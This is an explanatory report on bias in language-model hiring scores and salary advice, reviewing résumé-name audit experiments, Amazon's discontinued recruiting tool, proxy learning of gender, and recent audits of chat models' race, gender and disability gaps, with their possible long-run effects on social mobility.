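# Biased AI predictions in hiring and pay, and their long-run effects on social mobility

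## What the models predict and how a prediction could affect social mobility

Employers use language models to sort job applicants and to estimate what a job should pay, and workers ask similar models what salary to request. The outputs are biased when they differ by group among equally qualified people, for example between men and women or between older and younger applicants. These differences may have lasting effects, because a missed interview or a low starting salary can affect a worker's next job, and parents' incomes affect their children's prospects. How much a small difference in a model's output affects social mobility is an empirical question.

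A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions and match human preferences. The finished model can take in a résumé and a job description and return almost anything an employer requests, including a score from 0 to 100. But its developers did not build it to measure job performance, so the score may not predict anything about how an applicant would do at work.

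Older hiring algorithms have a narrower design. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one sold by the vendor pymetrics, which used no résumés or language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

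### From job search to offer

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six ways employers can ask a language model to judge applicants: a yes-or-no decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric that marks each qualification separately, a choice between two applicants, and a ranked list. All six are hiring scores in the broad sense, since each ranks, rates, accepts or rejects applicants. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When the model chose between two applicants, the order of their résumés changed which one it selected.

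An accountant in Denver who wants a new job might start by asking a chatbot what senior accountants earn, because many advertisements omit pay. Only 57.8% of US postings included pay information in September 2024, according to data from the job site Indeed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026). The chatbot's answer is a wage suggestion, a pay figure that a model gives to a worker as advice or to an employer as an estimate. It can change which jobs she applies for before any employer has seen her name.

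An employer's software may send an applicant's résumé to a model that returns a score. If the employer advances everyone who scores above 70, a bias that lowers scores by two points would eliminate someone who would otherwise score 71, but not someone who would score 74. If the employer ranks applicants instead, each person's place also depends on who else applied. Later, a recruiter may give the model two profiles and ask which person to call back. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses this task in its experiments, with a rating from 1 to 10 as an alternative. Some employers also use generative AI, which includes language models, to conduct the first interview.

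At the offer stage, the employer may ask a model for the market rate, and the applicant may ask one what salary to request. If both models are biased in the same direction, negotiation will not correct the error. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) includes a typical test of the advice applicants receive. The prompt gives a level, a field and a city (Denver), asks for an opening salary request, and tells the model to reply with only a dollar figure. The researchers vary a few words describing the person and run each combination 30 times, because the same prompt can produce different figures.

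### How many employers and workers use them

Published adoption figures range from under a fifth of firms to over nine tenths, mostly because they count different things.

The most useful survey on AI in hiring comes from SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, which questioned its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures cover AI of any kind, including tools that only schedule interviews.

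Companies that sell résumé services report much higher numbers. In Resume Genius' *Hiring Trends Report 2026* (2026), 58% of hiring managers said their company used AI to screen résumés, up from 35% a year earlier. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. A figure of 90% or more is also widely repeated. Bommasani and colleagues cite it for hiring algorithms in general, while Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, write only that employers "allegedly" rely on AI tools to that extent. SHRM's 27% is the safer starting point, though its sample was unweighted and the figure is already a year old.

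None of these numbers isolates language models that score applicants. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. The closest hiring figure, from the testing company TestGorilla, is that 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least initial interviews (Mearian, 2025, *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*). Outside hiring, NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 41% of firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia used language models to generate text around the end of 2025, which would include a firm that only uses a chatbot to write marketing copy.

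Even general AI use is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two US surveys from late 2025, with adoption rates of 18% and 78%. The lower rate counts every firm equally, while the higher one weights firms by employment, so large employers count for more. But weighting cannot explain most of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper based on a nationally representative survey, weighting by employment raised the rate from 18% to only 32%. Differences in the questions and in who answered them probably account for much of the rest. The figures also go out of date quickly. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that 61% of service firms in its region were using AI in August 2026, up from 40% a year before.

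Fewer sources record actual use of these systems than survey people about it. For older algorithms, the pymetrics records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For language models, the best record is of use by workers. OpenAI classified a sample of conversations and estimated that Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay in January and February 2026. In the sample, 26.3% of these messages involved arithmetic, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly one, and 18.4% concerned running a business. Another 40% were questions about what a role, a role at a named company, or an occupation pays, which would be roughly 1.2 million messages a day if that share holds for all messages about pay. Employers have published no comparable log of their own use.

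### Three meanings of mobility

Social mobility can mean movement within one working life, as when a clerk becomes a manager. A bias that delays such a promotion shows up in the person's earnings within a few years.

Absolute mobility is usually measured as the share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents did at the same age, after adjusting for inflation. General economic growth can raise it even if no family changes its place relative to the others.

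The mobility slope is about relative place. Researchers rank parents by income from 0 to 100, rank their grown children the same way, and fit a line:

expected child rank = a + b × parent rank

The slope b is the number of ranks a child's expected position rises for each one-rank rise in the parents' position, so a higher slope means less mobility. Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 35. Children of parents at rank 20 then reach rank 41 on average, and children of parents at rank 80 reach rank 59, a difference of 18 ranks. If b rises to 0.4 (and a falls to 30, since the average rank must stay at 50), the expected ranks become 38 and 62, and the difference grows to 24.

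A bias changes the slope between parents' and children's incomes mainly when it affects people from rich and poor families differently. A pay penalty on a group whose families are poorer on average would steepen the slope, as would a model that rewarded unpaid internships or expensive universities. A bias in favour of a poorer group would flatten it. A pay penalty on women could badly damage their careers but leave the slope nearly unchanged, because rich and poor families are about equally likely to have daughters.

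### What counts as bias

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group membership. Researchers look for it with paired audits, in which they submit applications that are identical except for an identity cue, such as a name, pronoun, graduation year or club, and compare the results.

Adverse impact concerns outcomes, whatever caused them. It means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, and US practice usually draws the line at four fifths:

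impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 signals adverse impact if the difference is too large to be due to chance. In the pymetrics data, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which is above the threshold. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, 10.62% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The pooled ratio doesn't show this because it combines those positions with many where the gap was small.

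Economists also separate discrimination by its motive. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group and will give up some profit to avoid hiring from it. Statistical discrimination can occur without dislike, because an employer who cannot observe ability directly judges each person partly by beliefs about their group's average. For example, two applicants both score 80 on an imperfect test, and the employer gives the score a weight of 0.6 and the group average a weight of 0.4. If the employer believes the two groups average 70 and 60, it estimates the applicants' abilities at 76 and 72. The estimates would differ even if the employer were right about the averages.

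Taste-based discrimination means giving up profit to avoid people one dislikes. This describes a language model poorly because the model has no profit to give up, although its training text records the choices of people who did act on dislike. Statistical discrimination is a better description, because the model draws on patterns in that text. If women's names appear alongside lower salaries, a lower figure for a woman is the better prediction of what comes next, even though it may be bad advice.

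A screener can pass a paired audit and fail an impact-ratio test, or the reverse. Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women and advances everyone who scores at least 70. The screener ignores names but deducts ten points for a year out of work, which more of the women have taken. Fifty men and 35 women advance. A paired audit that swaps the names finds no difference in scores, but the impact ratio is 0.70, well under the 0.80 threshold. If the employer then adds five points to every application with a woman's name, 48 women advance and the ratio rises to 0.96, but the screener fails the paired audit.

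Neither the paired audit nor the four-fifths calculation shows whether the ten-point deduction made sense. Castleman and colleagues therefore check both whether a screener ignores irrelevant cues and whether it selects the better applicant when one résumé has all the other's relevant qualifications plus some more. A coin toss would do well on the audit and, in a large pool, on the four-fifths calculation, but it would pick the better applicant only half the time.

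### The argument for long-run harm

The case that biased outputs could reduce social mobility rests on six premises.

1. Equally qualified people get different outputs. The evidence varies by model, group and task. A stated male gender raised salary advice by an average of $2,408 in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), whereas Castleman and colleagues found some models favouring Black and women candidates in occupations such as software engineering, and Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names in four models.
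2. People act on the outputs. The share of a difference in output that appears in the actual decision or wage is the pass-through. A recruiter who ignores the score has a pass-through of zero.
3. Errors recur across employers. Under shared-model screening, in which many employers use the same or similar models, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects is more likely to meet the same error at the next. The extreme case is systemic rejection, where every employer to which a person applied turns that person down. Bone and colleagues add an argument about pay: employers who all want the same people bid up those people's wages, and everyone else loses bargaining power.
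4. Outcomes feed back into later predictions and into workers' choices. A rejected applicant has a thinner résumé next year, and one who has learned to expect low pay may ask for less.
5. Early differences persist in earnings. Persistence is the share of an initial pay difference that remains after a given number of years.
6. The differences reach the next generation, because parents' income affects what children go on to earn.

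Some of these premises shrink the effect and others enlarge it. Suppose a model recommends a salary $4,000 lower for one of two equally qualified candidates. If 25% of that gap passes through to the offers, their starting salaries differ by $1,000. If 40% of that difference persists after ten years, it is then $400 a year, which is a small amount for a parent to pass on to a child. The effect could be much larger if the same shortfall recurs at each job change or if the error keeps the candidate from being hired, so a good deal depends on feedback and on whether the error is repeated across employers.

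The size of the harm also depends on what the model replaces. If recruiters advance White applicants at a rate 6 percentage points higher than equally qualified Black applicants, and a model does so at a rate 3 points higher, adopting the model narrows the gap even though the model is biased. Without a model, applications may not get a careful human reading. The pymetrics positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for staff to review by hand. Without a chatbot, a worker might not negotiate at all, since only about one job seeker in three does, according to research that OpenAI cites. If a chatbot suggests a lower figure to a woman than it would to a man, she could still end up with higher pay than if she had not negotiated.

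Comparing average gaps leaves out the variation between employers. Bone and colleagues note from an earlier field experiment with fictitious applications that human employers differ widely in how much they discriminate, so a person whom one firm treats unfairly can hope for better at another. A model shared by many firms could have a smaller average bias than those employers and still leave the people it marks down with fewer employers likely to hire them.

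## Résumé-name experiments and Amazon's recruiting tool

Employers treated equally qualified applicants differently long before they had software to score them. The size of that bias matters because a model replaces the human decisions that contain it.

Pay and employment records are a poor measure of hiring discrimination. Employers see references and interviews that researchers with survey data do not, so two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs in person. They matched the actors on height, dress and manner of speaking. But no two people match completely, and the actors knew what the study was about, which could change how they behaved in an interview. Written applications avoid both problems because researchers can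 randomly assign names associated with different racial or ethnic groups to the same résumé.

### Boston and Chicago

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. The researchers used birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among one race, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not identify as Black. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and a white-sounding name to the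 other.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The first rate is about 1.5 times the second, which is the source of the often-quoted 50% figure. An applicant with a White-sounding name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by as much as eight more years of experience did.

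Employers favoured the White names for 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black names for 3.5%, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of the employers discriminated. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Chance would also produce some cases of each kind of favouring when an employer calls only one or two people.

Better credentials also helped White applicants more. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. When Bertrand and Mullainathan sorted the résumés by a statistical prediction of callbacks instead of their own judgement, both groups clearly benefited from stronger résumés, though White applicants still benefited more. The usual theories don't easily explain this pattern. Statistical discrimination should weaken when a résumé gives more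 information, and under taste-based discrimination, employers lose more by rejecting a strong candidate.

### 108 large companies

In the newspaper experiment, each employer received too few applications to tell which employers discriminated. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied repeatedly to the same companies, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively White name on the other.

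Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants. After adjustment for the applicants' other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, or about 9% of the Black rate. The earlier experiment found a gap of 3.2 points, or 50%, but much of the difference between the two percentages comes from the higher contact rate in the later experiment. The higher rate still matters to applicants, who needed about 4.0 applications per contact with a White name and 4.3 with a Black one. The two results cannot show a trend over time because they cover different kinds of employer, and Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less than others.

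The gap differed greatly between companies, though some of the measured variation was due to chance. With 500 applications from each group and a contact rate of 24%, chance alone would typically move a single company's gap by almost 3 points if the outcomes were independent. Kline and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation was real, and put the standard deviation of the true gaps at 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of them to be a false positive. The other companies may also have discriminated, since the data were consistent with all 108 favouring White names at least slightly.

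The average gender gap in contact rates was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points. Clothing shops tended to favour women and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 percentage points lower than for younger applicants.

Some of these employers may already have used screening software, but Kline and colleagues doubt that algorithms caused the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little with the vendor that ran a company's hiring website. They also found much smaller racial gaps at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that central control of hiring can reduce bias as well as spread it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan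 (2026) later tested 14 language models with the same kind of name pairs.

### What names signal and what callbacks leave out

A name can also suggest social class. In Massachusetts birth records, 91.7% of White girls and 61.0% of Black girls with the names Bertrand and Mullainathan used had mothers who had finished high school. An employer who rejects Lakisha might be assuming that she grew up poor. A penalty on signs of a poor family would directly steepen the mobility slope.

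Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were judging class by comparing names within each race. If they were, names more common among the children of less educated mothers should get fewer callbacks. Those names tended to get more callbacks in all four groups of race and sex, though none of the four correlations was statistically significant. For example, 31.3% of Latonyas had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 77.2% of Aishas, but the callback rate was 9.1% for Latonya and 2.2% for Aisha. Each female name was on only about 200 résumés, so the rates for single names are imprecise. Kline and colleagues used more names and also found no reliable difference between names of the same race and sex.

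These comparisons make it unlikely that employers infer different class backgrounds from different Black-sounding names, but they don't rule out that employers assume everyone with such a name grew up poor. In a second test, an address in a richer neighbourhood raised callbacks, but it helped Black applicants no more than White ones. If employers were mainly concerned about poverty, a good address should have helped Black applicants more.

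The experiments also measure the effect of a distinctive name, which many Black Americans do not have. Some employers may not notice the name. The two experiments cover only applications made through newspaper advertisements and company websites, so they miss people who find work in other ways, such as through a friend.

Neither experiment measured job offers. If interviewers treated everyone equally after the callback, the ratio of 1.5 in callbacks would carry over to offers. It would grow if they discriminated again and shrink if they made up for the earlier bias. The older studies with actors found that, on average, minority applicants who reached an interview were less likely to get the job. The effect on pay is even harder to infer. Losing a callback from a company that pays badly has little effect on earnings, so the overall effect would be much larger if the most biased companies also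 paid the highest wages.

### The Amazon case

The most famous example of a biased hiring algorithm is a tool that Amazon developed and then dropped. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building programs to find promising applicants automatically. Some sources said the programs rated applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. These résumés had been submitted to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

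By 2015 Amazon had found that the system treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two unnamed women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants had, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

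The team edited the programs to ignore the terms it had identified. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates unfairly in some other way. Fortune (2018) went further, reporting that the team had concluded it could not stop the tool from finding new ways to discriminate. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described its results as almost random.

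It is still unclear whether the tool harmed any real applicant. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant that no formal decision depended on a score. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) described the project as a trial. But a recruiter who sees two stars next to a name may spend less time on that résumé, even without treating the score as an evaluation.

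No one outside Amazon could test the tool, and there is no published callback gap, impact ratio, or count of the women whose scores it lowered. Amazon trained it on the company's own past applications rather than on general text, so it was not a modern language model. The case is evidence of how a hiring model can become biased, but it provides no estimate of how much bias such models produce and little evidence of what today's chatbots would do with the same résumés.

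Amazon has since automated parts of its screening again. ERE (2022), a recruiting publication, reported on a leaked memo about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. In an undated statement, Amazon says that for some roles machine learning advances applicants before any recruiter has read their résumés, that recruiters review everyone else, and that the company monitors the outcomes by gender and race. A later Amazon page describes software used in the initial screening to rate how well candidates fit a role. Neither gives selection rates by group, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the results are fair. CGTN (2026) reported that by April 2026 Amazon also had software called Connect Talent that can interview applicants without a human present.

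### How a model learns a proxy for gender

A proxy is a detail that carries information about group membership without stating it. A model can learn to use a proxy even if its data doesn't record who is a man and who is a woman. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 past applications to predict whom its recruiters advanced. The men and women were equally qualified, but the recruiters advanced 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Fifty of the women had the word "women's" on their résumés, and the recruiters advanced 20% of those 50 too.

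| Past applications | Number | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 240 | 30.0% |
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| With "women's" | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |
| Without "women's" | 950 | 270 | 28.4% |

The model sees only the last two rows. Résumés with the word did worse, so the word helps to predict the recruiters' decisions. In logistic regression, a standard method that gives each term a weight and adds the weights up, the weight would be the logarithm of the ratio of the odds:

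weight of "women's" = ln[(10/40) ÷ (270/680)] ≈ −0.46

A new applicant with that word on her résumé then has predicted odds of advancing about 37% lower than an applicant without it, even though the calculation uses no information about her ability.

Now the company deletes the word and retrains the model. Suppose "executed" appears on 40% of the men's résumés and 20% of the women's, and has nothing to do with skill. The recruiters advanced 104 of the 360 people who used it (28.9%) and 176 of the 640 who did not (27.5%). A model with thousands of terms can combine many such small differences. The odds that an applicant in this pool is a man start at 4 to 1. Finding three unrelated words on a résumé, each twice as common among men, would raise them to 32 to 1. The weights on such words can favor men without the model having to infer anyone's gender.

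The example assumes that past decisions were biased. If the recruiters had advanced 25% of the men and 25% of the women, the word "women's" would have had no negative weight, however few women had applied. So Amazon's mostly male applicant pool does not fully explain the bias. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, attribute it to hiring data in which men were more likely to get the job. The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* describes a system that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data. Such a system could count a word found on 5% of résumés against an applicant just because it was unusual, even if the recruiters had been fair. Dastin does not say what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so the report does not establish which explanation is right.

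### Why deleting words is not enough

Parasurama and Sedoc tested how much information about gender remains in real résumés after details that reveal it are deleted. Using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, they matched men with women who had similar experience, degrees and skills, then trained classifiers to predict each applicant's gender. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier correctly picks the woman's résumé from a pair containing one man's and one woman's. Guessing would give 0.5.

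A simple word-based classifier scored 0.85 at predicting gender from the full text of résumés. Removing names and contact details lowered the score to 0.78, and also removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made almost no further difference. A more advanced model that could use context scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés, so it recovered some of the lost information. Its most useful words included "wellesley" (the name of a women's college) and "ballet" for women, and "forklift" for men.

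The researchers had to remove about 40,000 terms before the score fell to 0.54, and by then a separate model that predicted callbacks had become less accurate. They could lower the score to about 0.7 without reducing that model's accuracy. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found new proxies. The study shows that résumés contain gender information a screening model could use, but it did not measure how far such a model would favour men.

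Evidence from a related task suggests that models use the clues to gender that remain. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", a neural network placed more weight on the word "women". The deletion shrank the differences in accuracy between men and women and left overall accuracy about the same. But the models still tended to do better for whichever gender was more common in an occupation. For the simplest model, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's advantage in recognising women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

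*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender, though not ethnicity, was still easy to predict after anonymisation and the removal of gendered wording. The remaining clues reflect how the models describe men and women, which may differ from how applicants describe themselves. *Beyond the Name* (2026) adds that even when employers hide names, gender and nationality, a language model can pick up scattered clues to someone's background in every application it reads, while a human reader may miss them.

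## Bias in hiring scores from language models

Early tests of language models found a bias much like the one in the résumé-name experiments. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They added White- or Black-associated names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% that best matched each description. Résumés with White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black-associated names did significantly better in 8.6%. Résumés with Black men's names did worse than those with White men's names in every test.

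The result depended on how common the names were. The White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the US. When Wilson and Caliskan used rarer White names that matched the Black names in frequency, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The models' results therefore did not depend on race alone. Real White applicants could still benefit from this bias, because their names probably appear more often in text.

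Newer audits mostly test chat models, where an employer can directly ask whether to interview someone. Many of their results are in the opposite direction from those of older audits.

### Fourteen models and a reversal

Gao and colleagues told 14 chat models from eight developers to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the US. The candidates in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. The model saw one candidate at a time, along with the job's title, company and location.

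The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The callback gap is the difference between those two counts, divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. It uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If names had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate, and each group would come out ahead in about 698 of them. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

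χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves almost no doubt that the names mattered. The gap is about as large, in percentage points, as the one Kline and colleagues found at large US companies. But GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all candidates, and a Black name raised the chance of rejection from roughly 8% to 10%.

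None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Below, "none" means that chance could explain the gap.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, White | 1.92, men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | none |
| GPT-oss-120b | none | 0.68, women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 0.53, women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none | 5.80, women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, Black (weak) | none |
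| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40, Black (weak) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61, Black | 1.85, women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, Black | 0.18, women (weak) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70, Black | 0.41, women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, Black | 2.12, women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04, Black | 0.63, women |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60, Black | 0.67, women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01, Black | 0.84, women |

The weak results are no longer statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Without a correction, 14 tests of unbiased models would have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive.

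Most of the gaps are too small to count as adverse impact in US practice. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap of 5.80 points. Because the model advanced only a quarter of all candidates, this gap means it advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of roughly 0.79.

A gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 1,382 favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some may be random variation, because a model can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to prevent this, but the applicant still loses the callback.

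### The effect of post-training

Gao and colleagues suspect that newer post-training methods caused the reversal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tests the effect of post-training directly by comparing models before and after it. The study covers 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment, and 29 models, nine of them base models with no post-training.

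For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from government data on the skills, education and experience it requires. They made eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not. A short block of text near the top stated these facts outright. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in qualifications and often in identity as well. A regression separated the two influences:

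ln(odds of choosing A over B) = effect of identity differences + effect of qualification differences + effect of order

In the post-trained models, the coefficient for being female was 0.119. This gives a woman odds of about 1.13 to 1 (e^0.119) against an equally qualified man, so the models would choose her about 53% of the time. An extra year of education had nearly the same effect. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Disabled candidates were at a disadvantage on average, but the results varied by model.

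| Difference in selection | Base models | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black compared with White | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | −3% | −6% | −41% |

Across ten pairs of models that differed only or mainly in whether they had post-training, this training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models chose almost at random, so the effects started close to zero. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The advantage for women was equivalent to about 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 after, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

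The base models in this study already leaned slightly towards Black candidates. This also complicates the explanation that Gao and colleagues prefer, in which a model learns to favour White names from its training text and post-training then reverses the bias. But these base models are all newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and may have learned from different text.

The figures for human employers come from a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments in several countries, and other benchmarks would make the contrast with the models smaller. At the large US companies that Kline and colleagues studied, Black applicants received fewer contacts, but by less than 10%. In a US experiment on disability, employers showed interest in disabled applicants 26% less often. The tasks also differ, because the employers mostly had to infer race from a name and could reject everyone, while the models read a statement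 of each candidate's race and had to pick one of two.

### The disability penalty

The disability penalty was largest in the occupations where disabled workers are most common. It was also larger for candidates without work experience. Disabled candidates with work experience had odds about 7% lower than other candidates, and those without it had odds about 11% lower. Such a bias would do the most damage to disabled people looking for a first job.

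Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with public training data. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. The difference was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

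They also changed one label on a candidate, such as non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far the model's internal state moved towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer, post-training had raised this measure for women and Black candidates and lowered it slightly for disabled ones. These findings fit the idea that developers gave disability too little attention, but the evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to add training examples about disability, retrain the model and check whether the penalty shrinks.

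### Black men and lower-paid jobs

A language model can favour women and Black applicants on average but still penalise Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than equally qualified White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

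If men and women are equally common, the average effect of a Black name in these figures is only −0.07 points, so an audit of race alone could easily miss the penalty for Black men. Grouping candidates by race and sex together can even reverse the conclusion. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), counted all female or Black candidates as minorities and found that GPT scored this group higher on average than White men.

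If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants pass. At that cut-off, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias lowers a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raises a Black woman's by 1.7. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the advantages of being female and of being Black roughly added together, which left Black men ahead of White men. They did not find a special penalty for Black men.

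A model can also steer men and women towards different jobs. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model was asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified, should get an interview. The share of jobs for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Reversing the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt raised Ministral's share to 99.9%, so much of this variation had little to do with gender. Llama 3.1's share stayed at 41%, which makes its results the easiest to trust.

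To compare pay, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold until it chose women for half of the jobs. With five of the six models, the jobs that went to women advertised lower pay, by about 9% for Llama 3.1 and Granite, 13% for Qwen, 48% for Gemma and 57% for Ministral. With Llama 3, the jobs that went to women advertised about 16% higher pay. Ministral's figure deserves little weight because, before the adjustment, the jobs it chose women for advertised higher pay than the jobs it chose men for.

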